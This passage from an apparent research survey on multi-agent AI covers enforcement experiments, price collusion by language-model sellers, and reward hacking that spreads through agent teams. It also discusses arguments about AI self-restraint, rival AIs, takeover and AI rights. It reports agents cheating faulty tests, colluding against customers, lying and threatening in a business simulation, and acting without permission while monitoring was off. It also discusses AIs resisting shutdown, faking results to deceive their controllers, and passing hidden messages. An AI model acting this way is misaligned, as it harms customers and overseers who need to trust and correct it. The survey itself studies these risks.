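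Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on a human experiment in which about 93% of people ended up in the sanctioning group. Llama-3.3-70B's agents chose that group almost every time, but o1-mini's agents chose it only 28% of the time, and they contributed a quarter of their tokens or less 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, struggle to cooperate. But the reasoning model o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group at its medium setting, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, joined 59% of the time. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

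Every model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. But in *Outraged AI* (2025), four models punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost. Being willing to punish is also not enough if agents punish the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that high contributors often drew more punishment, except in the 32-billion-parameter model, which targeted low contributors.

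The option to punish can still matter a great deal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracked a model as it was trained on rewards for collective results. Without a punishment stage in the game, average contributions peaked at 81% of what agents had and later fell to 31%. With one, they stayed between 94% and 97%. But results like these can be sensitive to trivial details. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points just by swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions.

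### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents that design their own institutions seem to prefer a central enforcer. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 separate runs discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, but always wanted the system or an overseer to apply them. No run produced a rule under which agents would pay to punish one another.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write binding laws for a shared fishery. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that could not cover its needs dropped out permanently. The laws were short computer programs that could cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. Software tested each proposal and previewed its effects before the agents voted, then applied the laws that passed. Rehm used eight models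 and ran each condition 40 times.

When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of communities without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75.0% of those with laws. This result is promising but uncertain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When there were only just enough fish, the share was 5.0% with or without laws. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, it was zero without laws and 2.5% with them.

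In that hardest case, expelling a member early could have saved the others. Agents often drafted such laws but almost never passed them. Across all three levels of supply, laws whose preview showed which agent would be expelled made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then took one expulsion law and varied when it would take effect. It won 8% of votes when the preview showed who would be expelled, and 55% when the removal was set for later and the preview showed nothing. Giving voters the full program did not close this gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. Whoever controls the preview could therefore strongly influence which laws pass.

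Enforcement alone could not make up for a shortage of fish. Starting the community with a reserve of 100 units raised survival in the hardest case from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents passed laws to share the reserve.

### When the enforcer is dishonest

The regulators and mediators described so far were programs that followed their rules, but an enforcer with interests of its own may not follow them. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied this in 4,320 games. Five AI agents received 10 points each per round and could contribute to a common pot. One of them served as leader and could fine the others, who could offer the leader private payments.

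In one version, each point in the pot gave every player 0.5 points. A member who kept all 10 points therefore gained 5 and left every other player, including the leader, with 5 fewer. But the leader decided on fines and payments after the contributions, when it had already lost those points, so taking the money was pure gain for that round.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders less if those members had offered a bribe, even when the researchers told the leaders to put the group's earnings first. Members of Claude Haiku 5.5 groups rarely offered bribes, but their leaders judged fines so poorly that the fines reduced the benefits of cooperation. Nobody received the fines, so each one lowered the group's total earnings unless it led to enough extra contributions later.

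Baltaji and Varshney found that publishing everyone's contributions and offers, along with the leader's decisions, had mixed effects. When one member always kept its points and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication significantly reduced the group's earnings. The members could see what was happening but could not replace the leader.

In their fourth study, which tried giving the other parties a veto, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one host the platform. The host blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint. While it was honest, no crimes occurred. The researchers then programmed it to ignore its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, it let 71 crimes through. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its own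 false reports, penalising an innocent agent each time.

In the alternative arrangement, every organisation checked the record for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own accepted it, and a similar rule applied to complaints. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers acknowledge that this result followed from the design. The test also included only one dishonest organisation, which did not use its veto to block rivals' legitimate actions. Two organisations lying together might do more damage.

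The agents did little to correct the dishonest host. Its victims' organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed expelling the host's agents. People who set up such a platform can't count on the agents to notice a corrupt enforcer and act against it.

### What rules can reach

Software can block an action only if someone has defined it in advance. Defining crimes was easy in the town, where each crime was a separate tool. It is harder when the same action can be useful or harmful, such as deleting a file that may be someone else's work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents would lose under a ban that also blocked useful actions.

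Blocking tools largely fails to prevent harm that depends on what messages mean. Even with every crime tool blocked, an agent could use ordinary messages to mislead its neighbours or turn them against one another, just as Claude's agents in the original town had pretended to be poor to get help. Ng and Shen found that such tactics can do damage even under a mediator. They had AI attackers mention a real trade to an honest agent, then add a claim it couldn't check, that its partner was saving the best offers for someone else. The attackers also made bait offers meant to waste honest agents' time and goods. Honest agents earned 13% less against these combined tactics than against simple cheats. The mediator still guaranteed each trade that both sides delegated to it, but it could not make agents trust each other enough to trade.

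A platform's rules also apply only to what happens on the platform. An agent that cannot steal through a marketplace's tools may still be able to steal another way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast agent economy with few barriers separating it from the human one, and argue that people should design agent markets deliberately instead of letting them emerge. Where no platform can block an action, a penalty on the agent's owner may work better than one on the agent, because the owner has money to lose and can change the agent's instructions, which nobody did for Anchor.

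## When do AI systems cooperate too well?

Most of the experiments so far treated cooperation as the good outcome, but when sellers cooperate, their customers pay more. AI systems that set prices often keep them high together without being told to, and agents working in teams have copied one another in breaking their users' rules. These cases seem to contradict the claim that cooperation between AI systems does not arise on its own.

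### High prices without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) models a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 unit per item sold. If each seller considers only the current round, all four end up charging 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, the price a single owner of all four would choose, each earns 0.20.

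A seller that drops to 1.50 alone earns 0.34 in that round. But if the others then charge 1.33 in every later round, which is the grim trigger strategy again, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in each round afterwards. The price cut does not pay if the chance of another round is at least 0.14/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The sellers can keep prices high without communicating, as long as they can see one another's prices and expect to keep competing.

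Full cooperation among the four sellers hurts customers, who are not players in this game, more than it helps the sellers. When the price rises from 1.33 to 2.05, the share of potential customers who buy nothing grows from 2% to 24%. Under Lee's demand formula, customers lose the equivalent of 0.66 units per round, while the sellers together gain only 0.48.

### Do simple learning programs really collude?

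Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high, even when they cannot communicate. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each price is likely to earn in the long run, given the prices in the previous round. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on the table.

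Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of pricing programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut cost the program more than it gained. Programs without memory, which could not retaliate, priced almost competitively. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

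Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its partner's price usually dropped just as it did after a cut. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is not evidence that one program punished the other and then stopped.

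They also calculated each program's best possible plan against its partner. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best plan would have earned 17.5% more on average. In their view, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find such plans. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had learned separately, 80% of the price increase disappeared.

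*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives some support to the original view. A more modern learning method reached high prices within about 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning, and in 36% of simulations retaliation made a one-round price cut unprofitable. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this kind of test too weak, so the result doesn't settle the dispute. The learning is also still slow, since 50,000 rounds take almost six years if prices change once an hour.

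Some evidence comes from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had also adopted pricing software. Margins did not change significantly when only one station adopted it. This is consistent with collusion, but we can't tell from the prices alone whether the software had learned to retaliate.

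Drivers pay the higher price in either case, but the dispute matters more for the remedy. If high prices depend on a habit that two programs developed together, replacing one program should disrupt those prices, at least until the new pair learns its own habit. But a program that has learned a general strategy of retaliation could use it against any competitor.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at high prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose less when the researchers told the agents that pricing below the competitor usually brings more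 sales.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced the agent's notes with notes, taken from other runs, that warned against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the prospect of retaliation was at least part of the cause. This experiment provides more direct evidence than anyone has for the Q-learning programs. The main results also held for GPT-5.2.

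In 2026, Anthropic placed three to eight AI agents in a pricing game as sellers, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could talk over a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

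Anthropic describes the second result as collusion too. But equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Anthropic does not state how far the prices were above cost or how many games it ran. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

How much language models raise prices depends on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a market run by DeepSeek-R1 agents.

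| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Five sellers were too many for these agents to sustain collusion, but some models can sustain it in larger groups than others. In Lee's market, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72%, and a small DeepSeek model reached 24%. GPT-5 nano gained none of it because its prices drifted above even the monopoly price, which drove customers away.

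Mixing models did not reliably lower the profits from collusion. Markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than the models' separate results would suggest, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others could follow. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which slightly undercut it. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had raised the price.

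### Rule-breaking that spreads through a team

Agents can also harm outsiders by copying one another, without agreeing on anything or gaining from one another's actions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests checking its work was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

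When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the increase. Team agents also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when the record was empty. In a later experiment where all agents read the sentence, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

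Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an accepted cheat seems to give permission, and because any cheat shows them a method that works. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

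In networks of 256 agents where the record did not mark any work as accepted, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit does not always last. In another experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem.

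Similar behaviour has occurred outside such experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute described security tests in which agents coordinated without permission and acted against outside parties. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes that training models to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to the group.

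Anderson cautions that the agents probably found one another only after they had started looking for ways to cheat. The group may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and used models less likely to refuse such tasks, so the incident is weak evidence about how often its ordinary products would do this.

### Why copies act alike

As the flooded job queue showed, copies of one model tend to act alike. They have the same dispositions and often see the same instructions and data, so they can coordinate without a plan. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared software project, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name.

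In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues measured this tendency with open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, copies of a model matched 72% of the time and pairs of people matched 31% of the time. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies can match just by giving the answer that comes most readily to both, but to differ without talking, they need some difference between them or a reliable way to choose at random.

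Language models often choose at random in a way that depends on what they have just read. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, had groups of four agents decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The aim was for a third of the group to take part. If each agent does so independently with probability 1/3, all four make the same choice with probability

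(1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ = 17/81 ≈ 21%.

When all four agents saw the same random identification number, 91% of groups running on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. The models behaved as if they took part whenever the number fell in the lowest third of its range. Each agent took part about as often as it should have on average, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Telling the agents to choose independently reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69% respectively. The agents did much better when each had its own random number.

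Copies of the same AI system are less useful as a safeguard because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check every payment and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one fraud in 8,000. If they are copies that always miss the same frauds, all three miss one in 20, so the second and third agents add nothing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of failure monoculture collapse.

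Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. This should help, but different models can also make similar choices. Given the same identification numbers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models that Ezaki and colleagues tested agreed in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently.

### Measures that help both cooperation and collusion

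The mechanisms that helped agents escape the prisoner's dilemma can also help sellers run a cartel. Repeated dealings let sellers retaliate against one that cuts its price, a public record exposes the price cut, and a binding contract can fine the seller for it. Tewolde and colleagues' undercutting game resembles price-fixing, since the cooperation score is highest when both players name the top price of $5. If real customers paid that price, a contract that improved the score would be a cartel agreement.

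Closing private channels makes explicit deals harder, but sellers can still respond to public prices, and the closure can also block useful messages. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat that the record had not marked as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, only 18 did. A warning worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents copied it anyway.

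Training agents to be tougher with one another also has risks. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied to other agents, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of a later model. An agent that is hard to exploit may still cooperate with its rivals to profit at customers' expense.

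More promising measures change the payoff from harmful cooperation. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Charging sellers for the expected damage brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that set random prices lowered them further. For teams of programmers, Vaid suggests that the system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Each of these measures requires someone to decide in advance whose losses count.

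### Cooperation that includes the people affected

The pricing experiments count against the first claim if it means that AI systems never cooperate unless someone arranges it. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments had no contract and no instruction to cooperate. They did interact repeatedly and see each other's prices, but sellers in real markets often do too, without anyone intending to help them collude.

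The sellers had reason to cooperate only with one another. A rival can answer a price cut with its own, so each seller has to consider how its rivals will respond. Customers can buy less, but the sellers already account for that loss when they maximise their joint profit. Similarly, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with partners that responded to them and to exploit those that did not.

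The first claim is therefore more accurate if narrowed to say that AI systems do not automatically cooperate in ways that take into account the people affected. Someone has to give the systems a reason to count those people's losses, through training or through rules that change the payoffs.

Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that training can keep a model from copying a teammate's cheating. When the model could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which served the user but meant failing the task. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved better than the other models, but did not test this. Good conduct in one task may not carry over to other tasks or to every model from the same company. In Lee's single-model markets, for example, the most profitable cartel consisted of four copies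 of Claude Haiku 4.5.

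## Would a powerful AI limit itself, or would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Training and enforced rules both require people to act in advance. There are two arguments that people might be safe without either. The first is that an AI pursuing its own goals would choose not to become too powerful. The second is that several powerful AIs would stop one another from taking over.

### Gans's argument for self-restraint

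*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) puts the first argument into an economic model. It starts from Nick Bostrom's story of an AI with the goal of making paperclips that turns the whole Earth into paperclips.

Gans uses Piccione and Rubinstein's idea of a "jungle economy", where there is no law and the strong take whatever they want from the weak. Each person has some resources and a strength between 0 and 1. The AI starts with a strength of 0 but can spend resources to become stronger. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI robs the weakest people first, uses what it takes to become strong enough to rob the next weakest, and ends up with everything.

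Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs, each with its own narrow goal, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI therefore has to decide whether to switch on a specialist whose goal is to gain power rather than to make paperclips.

The specialist would soon be the stronger of the two and could take everything the paperclip AI had. Making the specialist hand over whatever it didn't need would not help, because it would use everything to gain more power. If the paperclip AI turned the specialist on, it would end up making no paperclips. It can make at least some without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist off.

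The paperclip AI would still switch on research AIs, for example to find a way of making paperclips out of wood. Research AIs can't take resources by force, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them. They would also avoid switching on AIs that specialize in gaining power, for the same reason the paperclip AI does. AIs in this world stay weak and can get resources only through voluntary trade, so their existence leaves people no worse off.

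### When the AI would take the risk

Gans's result requires that the specialist is certain to be disloyal. Suppose the paperclip AI has enough resources for 10 million paperclips, and a specialist could seize enough for 100 million. If the specialist is loyal with probability q and otherwise takes everything, switching it on yields 100q million paperclips on average. An AI that maximises its average output will take the risk if q is above 10%. If the specialist could seize a thousand times what the AI already has, any chance of loyalty above 0.1% would be enough. The AI may therefore switch on a specialist even if it doesn't know how to align it reliably.

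Gans considers whether the AI could give the specialist a better goal, such as gathering resources for paperclips and then stopping. The specialist could never be sure that its job was finished or that nobody would need it again. Since a shutdown might be permanent, it would keep itself running and keep gathering power. This is a good reason to think loyalty would be hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that the chance of loyalty is below 10%, let alone zero.

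A rival makes restraint less attractive. Gans's economy starts with one AI, but suppose there is a second that, with probability r, will switch on its own specialist and take the first AI's resources. Restraint is then worth only 10(1 − r) million paperclips on average. If r is 50% and a loyal specialist would keep the rival out, the first AI will risk creating one at a 5% chance of loyalty. Both AIs might prefer that neither had a specialist, but each has more reason to create one if it expects the other to.

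The argument also fails if an AI can improve itself directly, without switching on another. It can then grow stronger while keeping its goal, and it takes everything, as in the earlier result. Gans leaves open whether an AI that rewrites itself could bind the system it becomes to its original goals, and says the paper is not a call for complacency.

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. Salib, a law professor, argues that even an AI that retrains itself has reason to worry about what it will become. ("Worry" here describes how the AI would act and doesn't imply that it has feelings.)

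The main reason is that training can give an AI a different goal from the one it rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but to the first AI it would be wasting metal, so each would have a reason to disable the other.

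Making exact copies avoids retraining, but the copies may still be rivals. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copies will compete for metal. Salib expects many AIs to have such goals, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens in the world at large. Running on faster hardware is less risky for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice.

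Some readers objected that an AI that changes itself is not creating a rival. Salib replied that an AI with changed goals would not want to change back, so the original goals would be less likely to be achieved whether the AI changed itself or created a rival. The exception would be an AI that understood its own workings well enough to notice its goals starting to shift and stop the change in time.

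Whether an AI would hold back for this reason depends on which abilities it acquires first. Salib expects AIs to learn to recognise the danger, then to improve AI, and only later to align what they build, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that could improve itself but not align the result would pause, probably at around human level. If alignment were easier than improving AI, the AI would have no reason to pause, but humans would probably have solved alignment too.

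This ordering is plausible, but an AI that recognises a danger may still not avoid it. People understand the risks of building more capable AI and build it anyway. Salib attributes this partly to an arms race, and suggests that AIs could escape such a race more easily because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. But this argument works only if AIs can tell from a rival's code what it will do, yet can't tell what their own successors will want. An AI that could predict its rivals this way could probably also predict much of what its successors would want, so it would have less reason to hold back from building them. Salib concedes that reading a rival's code might be hard.

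AIs may also have little influence over whether a pause happens. Salib predicts one only if the AIs' preferences prevail, and companies currently decide what to build. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and reports that leading companies increasingly prioritize making AI better at programming and AI research. These companies often say publicly that they are on track for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An AI trained to do its assigned work can contribute to this even if a more self-interested AI would refuse.

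Salib suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs or faking results. This would limit the growth of AI by deceiving the people who are supposed to control it. Even an AI that never improved itself could do great damage, for example by hacking or by helping someone build a weapon.

### Many AIs in balance

If AIs don't restrain themselves, they may still restrain one another. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, points out that people already live among powerful institutions whose goals differ from theirs. The framers of the US Constitution divided power among institutions that could block one another, rather than relying on finding perfect rulers, and accepted slower government to avoid tyranny. The chapter proposes the same approach for AI, with many specialised systems, each with only the access it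 needs. An AI that is a small part of such an economy gains more by trading with the others than by fighting all of them.

The chapter also argues that trying to build one dominant AI would be dangerous even if the attempt failed, because a nuclear-armed state that expected a rival to gain control of the world would have a reason to attack first. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single project would attract ruthless people, could make one set of values permanent, and would leave nobody outside it to catch its mistakes. The essay acknowledges that a world of many AIs could put dangerous weapons in more hands and would face a constant risk of takeover attempts. It argues only that such a world deserves more attention as an option.

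The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, give a simple argument for preferring many powerful AIs to one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number of AIs share power, about 10% of them will share those values, and people could form alliances with other AIs, as small states do with each other.

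This reasoning depends on each AI turning out well or badly independently of the others. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they are all copies of one system, or share a flaw because their developers used the same methods, that chance could be as low as 10%. A few friendly AIs may also be unable to protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs.

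They are also unsure that a balance would last. In their basic model, the first powerful AI defeats the second if

time to prepare an attack < second AI's delay + time to prepare a defence.

If the second AI is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, it will be ready before an attack that takes the first AI 30 days to prepare. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the first AI wins before the second can respond.

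Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the conditions to favour a single winner. An attacker with modest resources can break into a computer system through one missed flaw, so the defender has to find nearly all the flaws. A balance is more likely if many AIs are similarly capable, or if none of them knows whether it is ahead, because each then has more reason to defend itself. Someone may have to create those conditions for rival AIs to keep one another in check.

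Copying could also undermine both the division of power and voting. Dividing power works among humans partly because a judge and a president are different people, and the judge may gain nothing from the president's success. If copies of one AI with the same goal held both offices, neither would have a reason to block the other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions to make war less likely, but an AI that could copy itself freely could create as many voters as it needed.

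Copies of an AI do not always cooperate, however. Salib's metal-benders would compete with their own copies, and in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, copies of the same Claude model sabotaged one another. An overseer that relied on AIs to disagree would therefore need to know whether their goals differed.

### Why the balance might exclude people

A group of powerful AIs might still want some form of law among themselves. An AI that stole from people could then become known as a thief, and other AIs might refuse to deal with it. On this view, AIs would respect human property to protect their reputations with one another.

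*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a rule of law among AIs would not have to protect humans. People respect one another's property without extending the same rights to animals, and nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could draw a similar line between themselves and humans. If humans could not put up much of a fight, two AIs dividing up the world would have no need to agree that most of it belonged to humans.

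AIs might also make agreements that humans could not join, for example by inspecting one another or jointly building a successor to carry out a treaty. Humans could ask to help design the successor, but they probably couldn't tell a fair design from one made to cheat them.

The Foresight Institute shares some of this concern. Its chapter warns that AIs might cooperate better with one another than with humans because they can make more binding commitments, and that they might communicate without people noticing. It also describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When someone asked it for investment advice, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hidden message and changed its recommendation.

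LLM agents usually cannot inspect one another's weights today, so the most elaborate of these agreements remain speculative. But AIs can cooperate at people's expense without such access. The pricing agents described earlier kept prices high for customers just by watching one another's public prices. No comparable evidence supports the hope that AIs would extend their own rules to humans.

The supplement goes beyond this evidence in assuming that humans would have nothing to offer AIs and no means of resisting them. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is less obviously true of the first AIs that can compete with humans, because they would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

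### Rights and trade as reasons for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a reason to keep the peace that doesn't depend on what other AIs think. They argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are even partly wrong, so the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment does little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off.

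They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the AIs' result first and the humans' second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Salib and Goldstein show that giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for humans, would remove the danger only for some payoffs. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of their 5,000 units, or the AIs would prefer to fight. Humans would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving the AIs alone. If humans could gain only 3,999 at the start, no division would satisfy both conditions. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that required humans to give up so much.

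Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 units from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

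The calculation gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is followed by another with probability δ, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Attacking is therefore worth more if the chance that trade ends after any given exchange is greater than about 1 in 1,667, however long the two sides could in principle continue. An AI that expected to overtake humanity soon might well put the chance higher than that.

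Even when trade is valuable, mutual attack can also be an equilibrium, because a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 units by attacking and nothing by waiting. If trade would bring each side a total of 6,000 units, each should choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade would bring each side 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Legal rights can therefore help by making trade more valuable, but each side still needs some confidence that the other will choose peace.

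Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these people could expect their neighbours to remain useful to them, and they could not copy a trading partner's skills.

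Rights would also let courts fine AIs, because an AI with property has something to lose. This would address a weakness of the punishment experiments, where penalties sometimes took away nothing that mattered to the agent. Gans, by contrast, mentions proposals to bar AIs from owning property and suggests that a self-restraining AI might respect such a ban. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs that would not restrain themselves.

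### What people could still offer

At first, an AI could trade for resources that humans own, such as land and computers. Once it had all of these it wanted, only human labour would be left to trade for. People may remain better than AIs at some tasks for a while, especially physical ones, but Salib and Goldstein doubt this will last.

Their longer-term hope rests on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less of something else. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and needs half an hour to prepare a tax return would lose $500 of work by doing it herself. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long. An AI could likewise gain by hiring people to maintain its computers, no matter how much better it was at the job, if that freed it for more valuable work.

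Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself, so it won't run out of time in the same way. It may instead run short of chips or electricity. If chips are scarce, people are useful because they can work without them. But people need energy to live, so if the AI is short of energy, it may do better to make the repairs itself and take the energy people would have used. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail.

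Comparative advantage also shows only that an AI can gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, not that it can gain more by trading than by robbing them. Suppose people own resources worth 100 units to an AI. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 20 units in the fighting, attacking is worth 30 units on average, so trade worth more than 30 would be enough to keep the peace. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 unit, trade would have to be worth more than 98.

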